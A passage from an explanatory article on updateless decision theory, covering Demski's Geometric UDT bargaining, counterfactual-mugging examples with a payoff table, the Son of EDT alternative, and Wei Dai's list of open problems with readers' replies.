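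A commenter objected that if people don't care which world is real under either hypothesis, the AI should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds describe what people want. If the odds describe uncertainty about unknown true values, he thinks people should prefer a guarantee that the AI won't ignore those values. He adds that people know his method is better by their true values, whatever those are. That is right only in comparison with an updating agent, and even then the two can tie. His method does worse than the ordinary updateless AI for people who value rainbows, giving them 100 instead of 200.

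Demski acknowledges a further weakness in the method. If one hypothesis can gain only when another loses, the product of gains can't rise above zero, even when every other hypothesis could benefit. In a broad enough set, every hypothesis has such a counterpart, so no bargain is possible. He suggests that the agent might bargain only on behalf of some "winning coalition" of hypotheses.

For the digit of π, the method's result depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If "odd" and "even" are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses to pay, because under "odd" it loses $100 and gains nothing. If a single hypothesis covers both possibilities, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 and the agent pays. Demski considers weighting each hypothesis by its probability so that the division matters less, but paying is a pure loss under "odd" whatever its weight. With separate hypotheses, the agent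 would pay if the Predictor also offered a second game with the parities reversed, because paying in both games would gain $9,900 under either hypothesis.

The bargain also depends on the default, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Suppose the Predictor will ask five times about one coin toss, and the agent starts with $500. If the default leaves both sides with nothing, the bargain maximizes the product of the final amounts on heads and tails.

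| Times the agent pays | Final amount on heads | Final amount on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, which matches the intuition that one should pay for a while but not forever. But under the default in *Geometric UDT*, an updating agent would have kept its $500 on tails, so the tails side has no reason to agree to any payment.

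### How far to pursue consistency

These repairs all give up some consistency between an agent's earlier and later choices. Consistency is also the main argument for ordinary Bayesian reasoning, since an agent with inconsistent beliefs can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. Updateless theory further requires an agent's acts to be consistent with every commitment an earlier version of it would have made.

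It isn't clear how far back the agent should go. Others may have studied its program before deciding whether to run it, which suggests going back to before the agent existed. But at that point it would know nothing about the world beyond what pure reason might reveal. An agent that also kept its mathematical beliefs from that point would be consistent, but few engineers would want to build it, because it may follow a bad strategy forever after being wrong once about a piece of mathematics.

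An alternative is Son of EDT, an agent that starts with EDT and then commits itself to a policy using everything it knows by that point. It would pay the Predictor only if it made the commitment before calculating the digit. It risks rewriting itself as soon as it is created, when it knows little more than what is in the updateless agent's prior. It might at least have to do some mathematics before concluding that rewriting was worthwhile, and it could use the results. But repeated rewriting could produce a policy with no simple description, so Son of EDT offers less of a general theory of rational choice.

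### Dai's doubts

Wei Dai has become less confident in his theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023), he writes that he is "really not sure" whether it is even on the right track. The theory once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a double and several puzzles about anthropics at once. He now thinks it replaced one open problem with many, and he lists seven.

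- Humans seem to care about themselves in particular, but the theory's utility function can't express a preference about "me".
- Agents can race to commit before they reason as well as before they observe, and the obvious ways of making an agent logically updateless may not work.
- The theory treats rival views about anthropic probability as different preferences. Dai doesn't know whether this is right, or where such preferences would come from.
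- A few CDT agents can do better than the updateless agents around them.
- Games between updateless agents are more confusing than games between CDT agents.
- The theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code. Humans can't, so it is unclear how they should reason about their logical links to others.
- Nobody has settled how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, or shown that the definitions lead to reasonable decisions.

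The fourth problem involves a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two updateless agents and one CDT agent are paired at random, and none knows which kind it is facing. Each updateless agent has an even chance of meeting the other. With the payoffs from the game with Clippy, each expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 if both cooperate and gets 1 if both defect, so they cooperate. The CDT agent defects against whichever one it meets and gets 5. One reader replied that it is always an advantage to be mistaken for someone whose choice matches yours. Dai is concerned that the CDT agent has good reason not to become updateless, which makes it harder to claim that updateless theory is an improvement.

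Another reader argued that infra-Bayesian theory had made progress on most of the list. The reader also claimed that no decision theory can do best against everyone, because a sensible agent playing Chicken against a rock will swerve, while two identical sensible agents will reach some symmetrical outcome, such as taking turns, so the rock does better than either of them. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory and that most of the problems he had listed were still "wide open".

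They also disagreed about the prior. The reader thought it was clearly subjective, because agents with different priors do well in different universes. Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. If it is, two agents that stopped calculating π at different points could disagree about paying the Predictor, and neither would be making a mistake.
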